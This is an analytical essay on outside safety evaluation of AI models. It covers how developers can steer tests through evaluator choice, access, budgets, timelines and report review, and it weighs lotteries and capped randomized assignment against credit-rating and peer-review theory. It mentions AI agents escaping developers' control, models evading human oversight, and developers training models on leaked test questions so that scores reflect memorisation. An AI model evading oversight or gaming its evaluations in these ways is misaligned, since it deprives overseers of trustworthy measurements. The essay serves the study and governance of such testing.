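# Who Tests Which AI System: Assigning Evaluators and Preventing Developers from Steering Safety Tests

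## Who tests an AI system and how a developer can steer the test

An outside safety evaluation is a test of an AI system, or a review of the evidence for its safety, by people who do not work for the company that built it. That company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is the *developer*, and the outside organisation or individual expert is the *evaluator*. Before releasing a new model, a developer's own staff usually check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it behaves as they intended. Evaluators repeat, extend or criticise parts of that work. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, gives the usual reason for involving them, which is that a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would.

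Some evaluators produce new facts, for instance by giving a model hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. Others judge whether the facts a developer supplies support its conclusions. Buck, writing on the forum LessWrong, suspects that these jobs need quite different skills and sees no obvious reason for one organisation to do both.

Non-profits, companies and government institutes all test AI systems. Among the non-profits, METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Scale AI, a company, has an agreement with the US government under which officials create benchmarks and Scale runs the tests. Government institutes also test models directly. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits the American and British institutes, CAISI and AISI, with concrete improvements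 to its systems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for licensed evaluators, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

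Nearly all of this testing is voluntary. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs the auditing institute AVERI, told Fortune (2026), "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts." *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists one upcoming exception, an Illinois law that will require yearly outside audits of the largest developers from 2028.

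### Independence and steering

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent when evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They add that an evaluator must be able to run and repeat its tests, and to keep doing so over time. An evaluator that is free to publish but relies on computing credits that a developer can cancel at short notice does not meet this standard. A quicker check, from Bogen's *Assessing AI* (2025), is whether the developer controls which systems are tested, which questions the evaluator may ask, and what the public can read.

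*Steering* is any act by which a developer changes the result or scope of a safety test without making the system safer. For example, a developer steers a test by picking an evaluator who would miss a dangerous flaw, but not by fixing a flaw that the evaluator found. Steering does not require bad intent, and some of it is useful, such as correcting a real mistake in a draft report. However, readers of the finished report usually cannot tell the useful acts from the others.

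### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer has almost finished a new model and wants outsiders to test whether it could help a novice grow a dangerous virus.

A developer can engage in *evaluator shopping*, which means choosing the evaluator, or the results, most favourable to it. It may know that one group sets easier tests or writes gentler reports than another, and choose that group. It may also engage several groups and mention only the most favourable one. Under Scale AI's arrangement, a developer can have its model tested first and then decide whether the US institute sees the results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that system cards, the documents developers publish alongside new models, sometimes don't name the evaluators, so outsiders have little chance of noticing a pattern. A developer may also have an innocent reason for its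 choice, such as having worked with the same evaluator before.

A developer can also steer the test through the evaluator's contract. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as bespoke and confidential, so the excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) are unusually informative. Those terms treat both the evaluator's own work product and the agreement itself as confidential information. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, though some decline, and promises that no payment depends on the results. That promise removes the most direct pressure to report favorable results, but it doesn't cover whether OpenAI will hire the evaluator again.

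Then the developer and the evaluator agree on the scope of the test. A model may do badly on questions about laboratory protocols and well on fixing a failed experiment, so the choice of questions can largely determine the result. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body of the large developers, lists confirming a developer's own claims as one purpose of outside assessment. Reviewers confirming such claims work within the developer's framework. They can find errors in it, as the Forum points out, but they may never consider a danger that the developer didn't list.

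Developers have the most room to steer a test through the access they give evaluators, and they often do so unintentionally. If an evaluator gets only the public version of a model, it may refuse every question about viruses, so the evaluator learns about its refusals but little about what it knows. OpenAI has given some evaluators versions without those safeguards, but by default it provides a model ready for public release. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to share only the minimum information necessary, which protects trade secrets but also lets the developer decide what is necessary.

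The computing budget for a test matters as much as the version of the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. A developer can therefore make the same model look safer, without lying, by funding only the smaller budget. OpenAI now sends evaluators guidance on drawing out a model's strongest performance. This should raise the measured danger, but the developer is still advising on the test of its own model.

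An evaluator can also leak information to the developer, because testing a model through the developer's own interface gives the developer the questions in readable form. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains this problem and reports a pilot that hid AVERI's questions from Google. A developer that keeps the questions could train its next model on them, and the next test would then partly measure what the model had memorized.

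A developer can also reduce an evaluator's access partway through an evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluations where outsiders get access like an employee's, recommends that the parties agree on access rights before work begins, because a developer might otherwise restrict access once the evaluator has found something worrying. Buck notes that if an evaluator with limited access reports its best guess, a developer with something to hide gains by withholding evidence, but if it assumes the worst, the developer's staff can dismiss it as ignorant. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators return "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, which seems the best option, provided that someone acts on it.

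A launch date can leave evaluators too little time for a thorough test, even if nobody wants the test to be shallow. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days with an unreleased model, got four, and cut the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR also reported that, according to Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade, outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

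The developer reads the evaluator's draft, and the stated purpose is to catch errors and secrets. A request to remove a laboratory detail may be sensible, but changing "failed to rule out" to "found no evidence of" makes a result sound more reassuring, even though it may look like a matter of style. In one of OpenAI's excerpts, the evaluator also needs written approval before publishing any research from the work. The power to block publication does not prove that a developer uses it, and OpenAI lists several reports that evaluators published after it had reviewed them for confidentiality and accuracy, including METR's on GPT-5. But Brundage and colleagues observe that the public record rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

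When the developer has a new model a few months later, it decides who tests it. It may also update the old model without having it retested, and a favourable report then stays in circulation after the product has changed.

### Three threats to independence

The developer can determine much of the outcome before the test starts by *selecting a lenient evaluator*, even if every evaluator is honest. If ten evaluators would each examine the virus question in good faith and three of them would raise an alarm, choosing one at random gives a 30% chance of an alarm. A developer that can guess which three they are can cut that chance to zero by choosing one of the other seven.

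The *renewal incentive* is an evaluator's incentive to soften a report because the developer will decide whether to engage it again. Kalkar and colleagues describe this as a problem of fees and repeat business, but it also exists without fees. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of some of their computing power, yet it has disclosed that this benefit, as well as its work with unreleased models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them. Grants can replace a developer's money, though an article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. METR would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. The incentive varies with what an evaluator has at stake. Buck writes that Redwood, his own group, would regret losing its official relationships with developers but would survive.

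*Familiarity* comes from long contact. After several years with the same engineers, an evaluator may share their assumptions and stop asking questions that a newcomer would ask, even when the evaluator isn't trying to win another contract. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Kalkar and colleagues describe the same problem across the field, where evaluators and developers share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. Ending an engagement will not remove this broader familiarity, because it exists before the first engagement begins.

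### Five ways to assign an evaluator

An *assignment rule* determines which evaluator tests which system. It applies to an *eligible pool* of evaluators that are competent for a given test, have clearance for the secret material and are free of conflicts of interest.

| Assignment rule | How an evaluator gets the job | Threats it reduces | Threats it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice | The developer picks | None | All three |
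| Choice by a public body | A regulator or similar body picks | Lenient selection; most of the renewal incentive | Familiarity |
| Random assignment | A lot decides within the eligible pool | Lenient selection; the renewal incentive | Familiarity, unless the pool is large |
| Rotation | A new organisation, or new people within the old one, take over after a fixed term | Familiarity; the renewal incentive near the end of a term | Lenient selection |
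| Specialisation | Experts in each area of risk, such as biology or cyberattack, test that area | None directly | All three |

Letting developers choose their evaluators has one merit, since a developer knows its own system and often knows which evaluators are good. A public body may lack that knowledge, and if it makes the choice, evaluators who want their contracts renewed have an incentive to please it instead of the developer. Kalkar and colleagues propose a version in which developers pay into a compulsory fund and a separately governed administrator selects, assigns and pays the evaluators. If the administrator sends the same group every year, the evaluators and the developer still grow familiar with each other.

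A lottery works only if the developer has no say in who is on the list and must accept the result. A developer that can influence who is eligible can still shop for a lenient evaluator. Pool size also matters, because a draw between two evaluators picks the previous one again half the time. Rotation guarantees that the evaluator eventually changes, but a developer that picks each successor can choose a lenient one every time. Until its last term, an evaluator also has a reason to please the developer in the hope of renewal.

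Specialisation is meant to ensure that evaluators are competent. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule at the licensing stage, so that a group approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically assess cyberattack capabilities. On its own, specialisation may make evaluators and developers more familiar with each other, since a narrow field has few experts and they meet the same developers repeatedly. It is easy to combine with the other rules, for instance by holding a lottery among biology specialists only.

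None of the five assignment rules gives the evaluator a better version of the model, another week, or the right to publish. In the virus test, an assignment rule governs the first and last steps, and the developer still controls the steps in between. An evaluator drawn by lot will write much the same report as one the developer picked if it gets four days, a model that refuses to answer, and a contract that lets the developer veto publication. The public may even be worse off, because the lottery makes that report seem more trustworthy than it is. The rules do provide some indirect help, since an evaluator with no contract renewal at stake can complain more freely about having only four days.

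### When the best evaluator is the familiar one

Suppose the best group at testing models on virology has already examined a developer's last four models. The developer pays the group, and the two staffs know each other well. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude the group, and a lottery might not select it. The test could then go to evaluators who have no ties to the developer but know less about which laboratory step would stop a novice, and they might honestly judge a dangerous model to be safe. If the expert group runs the test instead, outsiders cannot be sure that a mild report means the model is safe.

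Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer who has worked on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers during their careers. The Frontier Model Forum says that few people combine deep AI knowledge with expertise in biosecurity or cybersecurity. Excluding people for past ties to a developer therefore shrinks an already small pool.

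## What theory predicts when the tested party picks the tester

Economists have studied this problem in credit ratings. A company that sells bonds chooses and pays a rating agency to judge how likely the bonds are to default. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a seller that can look at several ratings and disclose only the most favourable. Each agency honestly reports an unbiased forecast and doesn't worry about losing clients. The published ratings are still too high on average, because the most favourable rating tends to be one that errs in the seller's favour.

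### How honest errors produce biased results

Suppose several evaluators each give an AI model a safety score. Each score is the model's true safety plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The developer sees all the scores and publishes the highest. The last column of the table is for a model that should fail because its true safety is one *s* below the passing line.

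| Scores the developer can choose from | Average inflation of the published score | Chance that the unsafe model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85*s* | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16*s* | 58% |

If a lottery picks which score to publish, the average inflation is zero. It is also zero if the developer has to publish every score. Readers can then average the scores, and averaging three cuts the typical error from *s* to 0.58*s*.

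A reader who knows that the developer chose the best of three scores can subtract 0.85*s* to remove the average bias. The corrected score still has a typical error of 0.75*s*, because the reader never sees the other two scores. Readers can't make this correction if they don't know how many scores there were.

The inflation grows in proportion to *s*, so it depends on how much honest evaluators disagree. On a ten-point scale, if evaluators are typically off by 0.2 points, publishing the best of three adds 0.17 points, which hardly justifies paying for two extra tests. If they are typically off by 2 points, it adds 1.7. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain the timing of the inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Sellers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone could not explain why the inflation had appeared only recently. Their explanation is that assets became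 more complex, so ratings of the same asset began to differ enough to make shopping worthwhile.

AI safety tests are probably at the complex end. Two groups that grade the same multiple-choice exam should agree, but two groups that test whether a model could help a novice grow a virus may choose different questions, prompts and computing budgets. Estimating *s* for such a test would require several groups to examine the same model independently. If their errors are correlated, the developer gains less from shopping. With a correlation of one half, choosing the best of three scores inflates the result by 0.60*s* instead of 0.85*s*. However, publishing every score would not remove the error that all the evaluators share.

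### How much a mild report is worth to the evaluator

The renewal incentive affects what the evaluator writes. Suppose an evaluator has finished its tests and can word its report mildly or harshly. Let *p*(mild) and *p*(harsh) be the probabilities that the developer engages it again after each kind of report, and let *V* be the present value of the future work that re-engagement would bring. The evaluator can expect *p*(mild) × *V* after a mild report and *p*(harsh) × *V* after a harsh one, so:

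gain from softening = [*p*(mild) − *p*(harsh)] × *V*

*V* includes anything the evaluator would lose along with the relationship, such as fees, consulting work or early access to new models.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Each yearly engagement leaves the evaluator with $100,000 after costs, and it values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. The developer re-engages it 90% of the time after a mild report and 50% of the time after a harsh one. If the evaluator writes only mild reports after this year, *V* is about $474,000. Softening this year's report raises the chance of re-engagement by 40 percentage points, so it is worth 40% of *V*, or about $189,000. That is nearly two years' earnings from this client.

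Under random assignment, the chance of being drawn next time is the same after either report, such as one in ten in a pool of ten. The difference between the two probabilities is zero, so the gain is zero however large *V* is. A single non-renewable term has the same effect, because both probabilities are zero.

If terms are renewable, rotation reduces the incentive but removes it only in the last term, when the developer has no renewal left to offer. Suppose the evaluator in the example can serve at most three one-year terms. Softening is then worth about $65,000 in the first year, $36,000 in the second and nothing in the third.

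These results hold only if the report has no other effect on the evaluator's prospects. If the developer can dismiss an evaluator before its term ends, remove it from the eligible list or hire its staff, a harsh report again puts the evaluator's prospects at risk. If a lottery assigns one company's evaluators but its competitors still choose their own, an evaluator that is harsh on the first company may also lose business from the others.

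Changing who pays could also reverse the incentive. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may end up "rubber stamping", and they suggest insurers as one alternative payer. An insurer that must cover the damage from a missed danger has a reason to rehire an evaluator that finds dangers. In the formula, *p*(harsh) could then exceed *p*(mild) when the harsh report is accurate. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well such arrangements work.

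### What a lottery does not fix

An evaluator's score can be wrong for several reasons. Write it as

score = true safety + *a* + *b* + *e*

where *a* is the error that comes from limited access to the model, *b* is the evaluator's usual leniency and *e* is chance. A developer that shops after seeing results selects for a favourable *e*. A developer that knows the evaluators' reputations can select for a high *b* before anyone runs a test, which is cheaper because it pays for only one evaluation.

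A lottery prevents both kinds of selection, but it does not remove the pool's average *b*. If the eligible evaluators are on average half a point too lenient, perhaps because most of them share the developers' view of which risks matter, then scores under a lottery will also be half a point too lenient on average. The access error *a* also remains, whichever evaluator the lottery picks.

Assigning the evaluator by a fair draw doesn't reduce the chance error in a single score. A plain lottery may also pick a less expert evaluator, though the lottery's designer can limit this loss of expertise.

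The lottery fails if the developer can refuse to take part. In the earlier example, where the developer can guess which three of ten evaluators would raise an alarm, a binding draw keeps the chance of an alarm at 30%. If the developer can reject one name and ask for another draw from the remaining nine, the chance falls to about 7%. With two rejections it falls below 1%. A developer that can decline outside testing altogether can withdraw when the lottery picks a strict evaluator, without having to find a lenient one. Nearly all outside testing of AI is voluntary, so a lottery would have this weakness almost everywhere.

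### Whether reputation corrects the bias

A common reply is that the market will solve this problem, because an evaluator that keeps calling dangerous models safe will lose its reputation, and sceptical readers will discount a report from an evaluator the developer chose. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) tests this reply in a model that includes both reputation and sceptical readers.

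In their model, an investment is good or bad with equal probability, and only a bad one can default. A rating agency receives a private signal of the investment's quality, which is right more than half the time. The agency proposes a rating to the seller, who pays the fee only if they publish it. Sophisticated investors understand these incentives, while trusting investors take ratings at face value. If the agency gives a good rating despite a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on.

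The agency inflates its rating when the fee is larger than the expected cost to its reputation, which is the probability that investors catch the inflation multiplied by the future profits the agency would then lose. Reputation restrains the agency less when there are many trusting investors, because they overpay for highly rated assets and this lets the agency charge more for a good rating. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflated ratings in boom times, when more investors are trusting and defaults are rarer.

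In a two-period version of the model, the agency always inflates its ratings in the second period, when it has no future business to protect. It loses its current fee if it gives a bad rating, so it has an immediate reason to inflate, and only the prospect of future business restrains it. By contrast, an evaluator with a fixed fee gets paid whatever it finds, so its reason to soften its findings is the hope of renewal, which is absent in its last term. A single non-renewable term therefore needs a fixed fee as well. OpenAI's promise that payment won't depend on results would meet that condition.

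When rating agencies inflate their ratings, sophisticated investors learn nothing from a good rating and refuse to buy at the high price. Trusting investors still buy, and total welfare is lower than it would be with no rating agency. The problem looks worse for AI, because a sceptical investor can decline to buy a bond, but someone who distrusts a safety report is still exposed if a stranger uses the model to help start an epidemic.

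Competition alone doesn't solve the problem either. Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies produce a worse outcome than one honest agency, because the seller has more ratings to choose from. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings, so competition helps if it makes agencies honest. The best outcome in their model comes from requiring the seller to buy ratings from both agencies, because neither can then gain by flattering the seller, and investors see all the available information.

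Reputation is probably a weaker check on AI evaluators than on the agency in this model. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell for certain after a default whether the agency lied, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". An AI system that could help someone build a weapon may circulate for years without anyone using it that way, so a false reassurance may never come to light. Even after an incident, a confidential contract could keep outsiders from learning what the evaluator had seen, so they couldn't tell a softened finding from an honest mistake.

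Some AI evaluators, however, take no fees, and in the model a low fee makes honesty more likely. Many also want to prevent disasters, a motive the model leaves out. But there are only a few large AI developers, so each one matters a great deal to an evaluator. In the model, agencies inflate ratings more for large and repeat clients, and Bolton and colleagues cite ratings data that fit this prediction.

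They also use the model to examine reforms. If sellers pay in advance, regardless of the rating, agencies have no reason to inflate ratings, but sellers can still shop for a favorable one. If every rating a seller pays for must also be made public, the outcome in the model is the best that the agencies' information allows. In practice, a seller could still sound out agencies informally before commissioning a rating.

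But an agency paid in advance gets the same fee for careful and careless work, so it has a reason to do the cheapest analysis it can. This is why Bolton and colleagues also want someone to oversee rating methods. Random assignment has the same problem. An evaluator that receives a fixed fee and can't affect its chance of being drawn again has no financial reason to soften its report, but also none to work hard. I think this is the most important drawback of a lottery apart from lost expertise, and somebody would have to check the quality of the evaluators' work to contain it.

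### When the developer knows what the test contains

A developer can also prepare for a test if it knows what an evaluator will ask. Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game in *Strategic Evaluation*. The evaluator wants a model that does well across a large set of tasks that matter to society, some more than others. But the evaluator knows only some of these tasks, and the developer may know others, for instance from its private safety tests.

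This is a realistic starting point, at least for public tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) counted the benchmark questions that covered risks named in EU rules on AI and found 31 on offensive hacking, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and none on evading human oversight or on AI research and development.

The game has three steps:

1. The evaluator announces how it will score models and how it will select the tasks.
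2. The developer chooses what kind of model to build.
3. The evaluator selects the tasks and publishes the score.

If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer's best response is to train for that list. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator doesn't know every task, no fixed list can guarantee the best model for society, because for any list there is some possible set of important tasks on which the developer's choice falls short. This holds even if the developer never sees the exact questions, because knowing the type of task is enough to train for it.

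Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a private list. The developer has to guess what is on the list, so its best response is to do well on average across the tasks it thinks might be there. If it suspects the evaluator could test for some danger, it has a reason to work on that danger, even if the evaluator has never thought of it. An evaluator that knows less than the developer can therefore get a better result by revealing less.

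The size of the improvement depends on the developer's beliefs. Let *B* be the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task, and let *D* be the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between what the developer expects the evaluator to test and what matters to society. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most 4*BD*, so it is zero if the developer's expectations match society's needs exactly. But the loss can never exceed *B*, so the bound is uninformative once *D* reaches one quarter. If a developer is sure that an evaluator can't test for some danger, the test gives it no incentive to work on that danger, with or without randomness.

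Repeated testing gradually reveals the evaluator's list of tasks to the developer. Revealing more tasks per round makes the score steadier but teaches the developer more about future rounds. With 400 possible tasks, the proven guarantee provides no assurance after about 133 have been revealed, which takes 34 rounds at four tasks per round but only five at 32. The evaluator can recover by finding and filling gaps in its list, for example after users report failures that the test missed.

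Truong and colleagues simulated this using MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. They used 48 AI test takers' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills, and built a pool of 400 tasks from them. The simulated evaluator knew about four of the skills, which left it with 90 of the tasks. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills, so getting better at one meant getting worse at another.

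When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the other four skills, and publishing more tasks didn't help. With a random private draw, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible result for society. Without corrections to the list, losses kept growing over 200 rounds, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With corrections, losses rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and update the list slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

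The experiment used real exam data but a simulated developer, whose beliefs the researchers chose. No company changed how it trained a model in response to these tests. The researchers' formula for how many tasks to reveal per round was also rough. It gave about 10 tasks where 3 worked best in the simulation, and about 12 where 34 worked best, although in the second case a wide range of choices did almost equally well. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

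A later simulation by an overlapping team, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), had more mixed results. It used language models to play some of the companies and other actors in a market for AI. Moving from public to private tests brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks, but further from it on a few. Private tests are also harder for the public to check. As a compromise, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) suggests that evaluators publish their procedures but keep the questions in current use secret.

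Truong and colleagues randomise tasks, not evaluators, but their result is relevant to the choice of evaluator if different evaluators run different tests. A developer that picks its evaluator before training ends knows roughly what the test will cover, much as if the evaluator had published a list of its tasks. If a lottery picks one of ten evaluators after the model is finished, the developer has to prepare for all ten. The lottery loses much of this advantage if the developer learns the result early or can predict the next evaluator from a rotation schedule. If all ten evaluators rely on the same public benchmarks, the developer can prepare for those benchmarks whichever evaluator is drawn.

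## Random assignment with a limit on lost expertise

A plain lottery can assign a safety test to an evaluator that knows little about the danger being tested. Computer science conferences have a similar problem, because they need expert reviewers for thousands of papers and some reviewers try to manipulate who gets which paper. Since 2020, researchers have developed lotteries that limit this manipulation while giving up as little expertise as possible, and several large conferences have used them.

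### How reviewers manipulate the match

Before a conference assigns papers to reviewers, software scores how well each reviewer is likely to judge each paper. The score usually combines the similarity between the paper and the reviewer's publications, the overlap in subject areas, and the reviewer's *bid*, a statement of interest in the paper. The organisers then use the assignment with the highest total score.

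Dishonest reviewers can use bids to get the papers they want. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, cite a case in which investigators found that reviewers and authors had colluded to bid for each other's papers and get them accepted. Other reviewers bid for papers they want to reject, for example because the papers compete with their own work. Abolishing bids would not solve the problem. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* shows that colluding authors and reviewers can also manipulate the text comparison. An author can add background sentences that resemble the reviewer's past work, and the reviewer can curate a public list of publications, according to *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026).

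Jecmen and colleagues simulated bid manipulation using made-up bids and data from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. One malicious reviewer bid for a target paper and against all other papers. The reviewer whose past work was eighth closest to the target never got the paper without bidding, but always got it with this strategy. Even the hundredth-closest reviewer got it more than a quarter of the time.

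### Capping the probability of each pairing

The solution that Jecmen and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. Give each reviewer–paper pair a probability instead of a yes or a no.
2. Find the probabilities that maximise the expected total score, which is the sum of probability × score over all pairs. Each paper's probabilities must add up to the number of reviews it needs, and each reviewer's must add up to no more than the number of papers they can handle. No single probability may exceed a cap, *q*.
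3. Draw one assignment at random, in such a way that every pair has the probability found in step 2.

A cap of 1 gives the usual assignment without any lottery. With a cap of 1/2, no reviewer has more than an even chance of getting any particular paper, whatever their bid or motive. In the simulation, this cap held the malicious reviewer's success rate to 50%. Reviewers from distant fields succeeded slightly more often, though still rarely, because more people had some chance of getting each paper.

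The draw in step 3 has to keep each reviewer within their workload limit. Suppose two papers each need one reviewer, two reviewers can each take one paper, and each reviewer has a probability of 1/2 of getting each paper. If the organisers flipped a separate coin for each paper, both papers would go to the same reviewer half the time. They can avoid this by flipping one coin to choose between the two valid assignments, which keeps every probability at 1/2.

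For a whole conference, the software finds a loop of reviewer-paper pairs whose probabilities are still between 0 and 1. It raises every other probability in the loop and lowers the rest by the same amount, until one of them reaches 0 or 1. Because the loop alternates between reviewers and papers, each reviewer's and each paper's total stays the same. The software picks the direction of the change at random, with odds that keep each pair's overall probability at the value set in step 2. It repeats the whole process until every probability is 0 or 1.

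### What the cap costs

Suppose one AI system needs one evaluator, and three are available with expertise scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. If each evaluator's chance of selection is capped at 1/2, the best option is to choose between the top two with equal probability, which gives an expected expertise of (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.80. With a cap of 1/3, all three must have the same chance, and the expected expertise is 0.70. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a pool with one outstanding evaluator and two weak ones.

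| Cap on any one pairing | Expected expertise, scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | Expected expertise, scores 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no lottery) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

With a cap of 1/2, the first pool keeps 89% of the best possible expertise, while the second keeps only 67%. For one test and any cap from 1/2 to 1,

expected loss = (1 − *q*) × (best score − second-best score)

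The amount of expertise lost to the lottery therefore depends on how much worse the second-best evaluator is than the best. If the two are equally good, a cap of 1/2 loses no expertise. The loss is also smaller when the best evaluator is too busy to do every test. If two systems need testing and each evaluator can take only one, the second-best evaluator has to test one of them anyway, and the lottery only decides which.

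The cap can't be arbitrarily low. With three evaluators and one test, the probabilities must add up to 1, so the cap must be at least 1/3. Jecmen and colleagues encountered this limit with a small conference that had 24 reviewers and needed three reviews per paper. Under a cap of 0.1, each paper would have received at most 2.4 reviews on average.

In their main result, on data from ICLR 2018, a cap of 1/2 kept 90.8% of the highest possible total score. When they instead maximised the expected score of the worst-served paper, the same cap kept 92.7% of the best possible value. Two later papers give figures for looser caps: *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) and *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Both also used data from AAMAS 2015, a conference on autonomous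 agents.

| Data | Papers | Reviewers | Cap | Share of best total score kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 911 | 2,435 | 0.5 | 90.8% | Jecmen and colleagues |
| AAMAS 2015 | 613 | 201 | 0.8 | 95% | Xu and colleagues |
| ICLR 2018 | 911 | 2,435 | 0.9 | 95% | Xu and colleagues |
| AAMAS 2015 | 601 | 213 | 0.9 | 99.2% | Cui and colleagues |
| ICLR 2018 | 911 | 2,435 | 0.9 | 99.5% | Cui and colleagues |

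The two ICLR figures for a cap of 0.9 disagree, and the lower one is hard to reconcile with the 90.8% at a cap of 0.5. Organisers could use the usual assignment 80% of the time and the 0.5 lottery the other 20%, which would keep every probability at or below 0.9 and retain at least 98.2% of the best score. The teams may have built their scores differently. Cui and colleagues, for instance, added simulated bids to datasets that had none.

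*Looking for Bidding Teammates* estimates that the method lowers assignment quality by 5–15%. Any such figure should be reported with the cap on the probability of each assignment, because a cap of 0.9 preserves quality mainly by changing so little. A reviewer who manipulates the scores can still get the target paper nine times out of ten.

### When several evaluators are friendly

The cap applies to each pairing separately, so it can fail when more than one evaluator would favour the developer. In the first pool above, suppose the evaluators with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 are both lenient. With a cap of 1/2, each has a 1/2 chance of being chosen and the strict evaluator has no chance, so the developer is certain to get a lenient evaluator.

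Jecmen and colleagues' version of the method can close this gap. The organisers estimate the probability that each reviewer would be dishonest about each paper. They then limit both the risk from each reviewer-paper pair and the expected number of dishonest reviewers on each paper. In the example, limiting the two lenient evaluators' combined chance of assignment to 1/2 would give the strict evaluator the other 1/2 and reduce expected expertise from 0.80 to 0.70. The method depends on the accuracy of the organisers' estimates, and it treats the reviewers' dishonesty as independent, so it can't represent a deal involving two reviewers.

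Organisers can also set a different cap for each pair. If they think a reviewer has a 20% chance of being dishonest about a paper and will accept a 10% risk, they can cap the probability of that assignment at 1/2. This gives them an option between banning a reviewer who once worked with the author and ignoring the connection. A low cap might also be an option for an expert AI evaluator with past ties to a developer.

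If each paper gets several reviewers, the organisers may also want to avoid assigning close associates to the same paper. Finding the best assignment under arbitrary rules about pairs of reviewers is computationally intractable in general, but it is feasible if the reviewers fall into separate groups, such as institutions, and no paper may have two from the same group. On the ICLR data, with random groups of 15 and a cap of 1/2, adding this rule did not lower the assignment's score. Even with three very large groups, the assignment kept 99.1% of the score it would have had without the rule.

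### Measuring the cost in real reviews

All these percentages refer to scores that software calculated before anyone had written a review. If the scores predict expertise poorly, an assignment that loses 10% of the total score might lose much more or much less than 10% of the actual expertise.

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to check this using reviews from two events that had already run the lottery. The lottery sometimes sends a paper to a reviewer who would not have received it under the usual rule, so the reviews provide information about rules the organisers never used.

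Suppose the lottery gave a reviewer a 50% chance of getting a paper, and another rule would have given them the paper for certain. On average, only half of such pairs show up in the data, so each one that does counts twice in an estimate for the other rule. In general, the researchers weight each review by

probability of the pair under the other rule ÷ probability of the pair under the lottery

and then average the weighted quality of the reviews. This only works for pairs that had some chance in the actual lottery. For the others, the researchers first calculated how high or low the average could be if every missing review were as good or as bad as the scale allows. They then narrowed this range with assumptions, for example that a reviewer with a higher bid, a closer text match and a closer subject match is at least as expert. The assumption is imperfect. Among pairs they could compare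 in this way, it held in about 80% of cases at one event and 76% at the other.

The smaller event was TPDP 2021, a privacy workshop with 95 papers, 35 reviewers and a cap of 0.5. The larger was AAAI 2022, one of the biggest AI conferences. There, the study covered the assignment of 8,450 papers to 3,145 senior reviewers, with a cap of 0.52. The researchers measured quality by reviewers' self-reported expertise on each paper, on a scale from 1 to 4 at TPDP and from 0 to 5 at AAAI. They found similar results when they used reviewers' confidence in their reviews instead.

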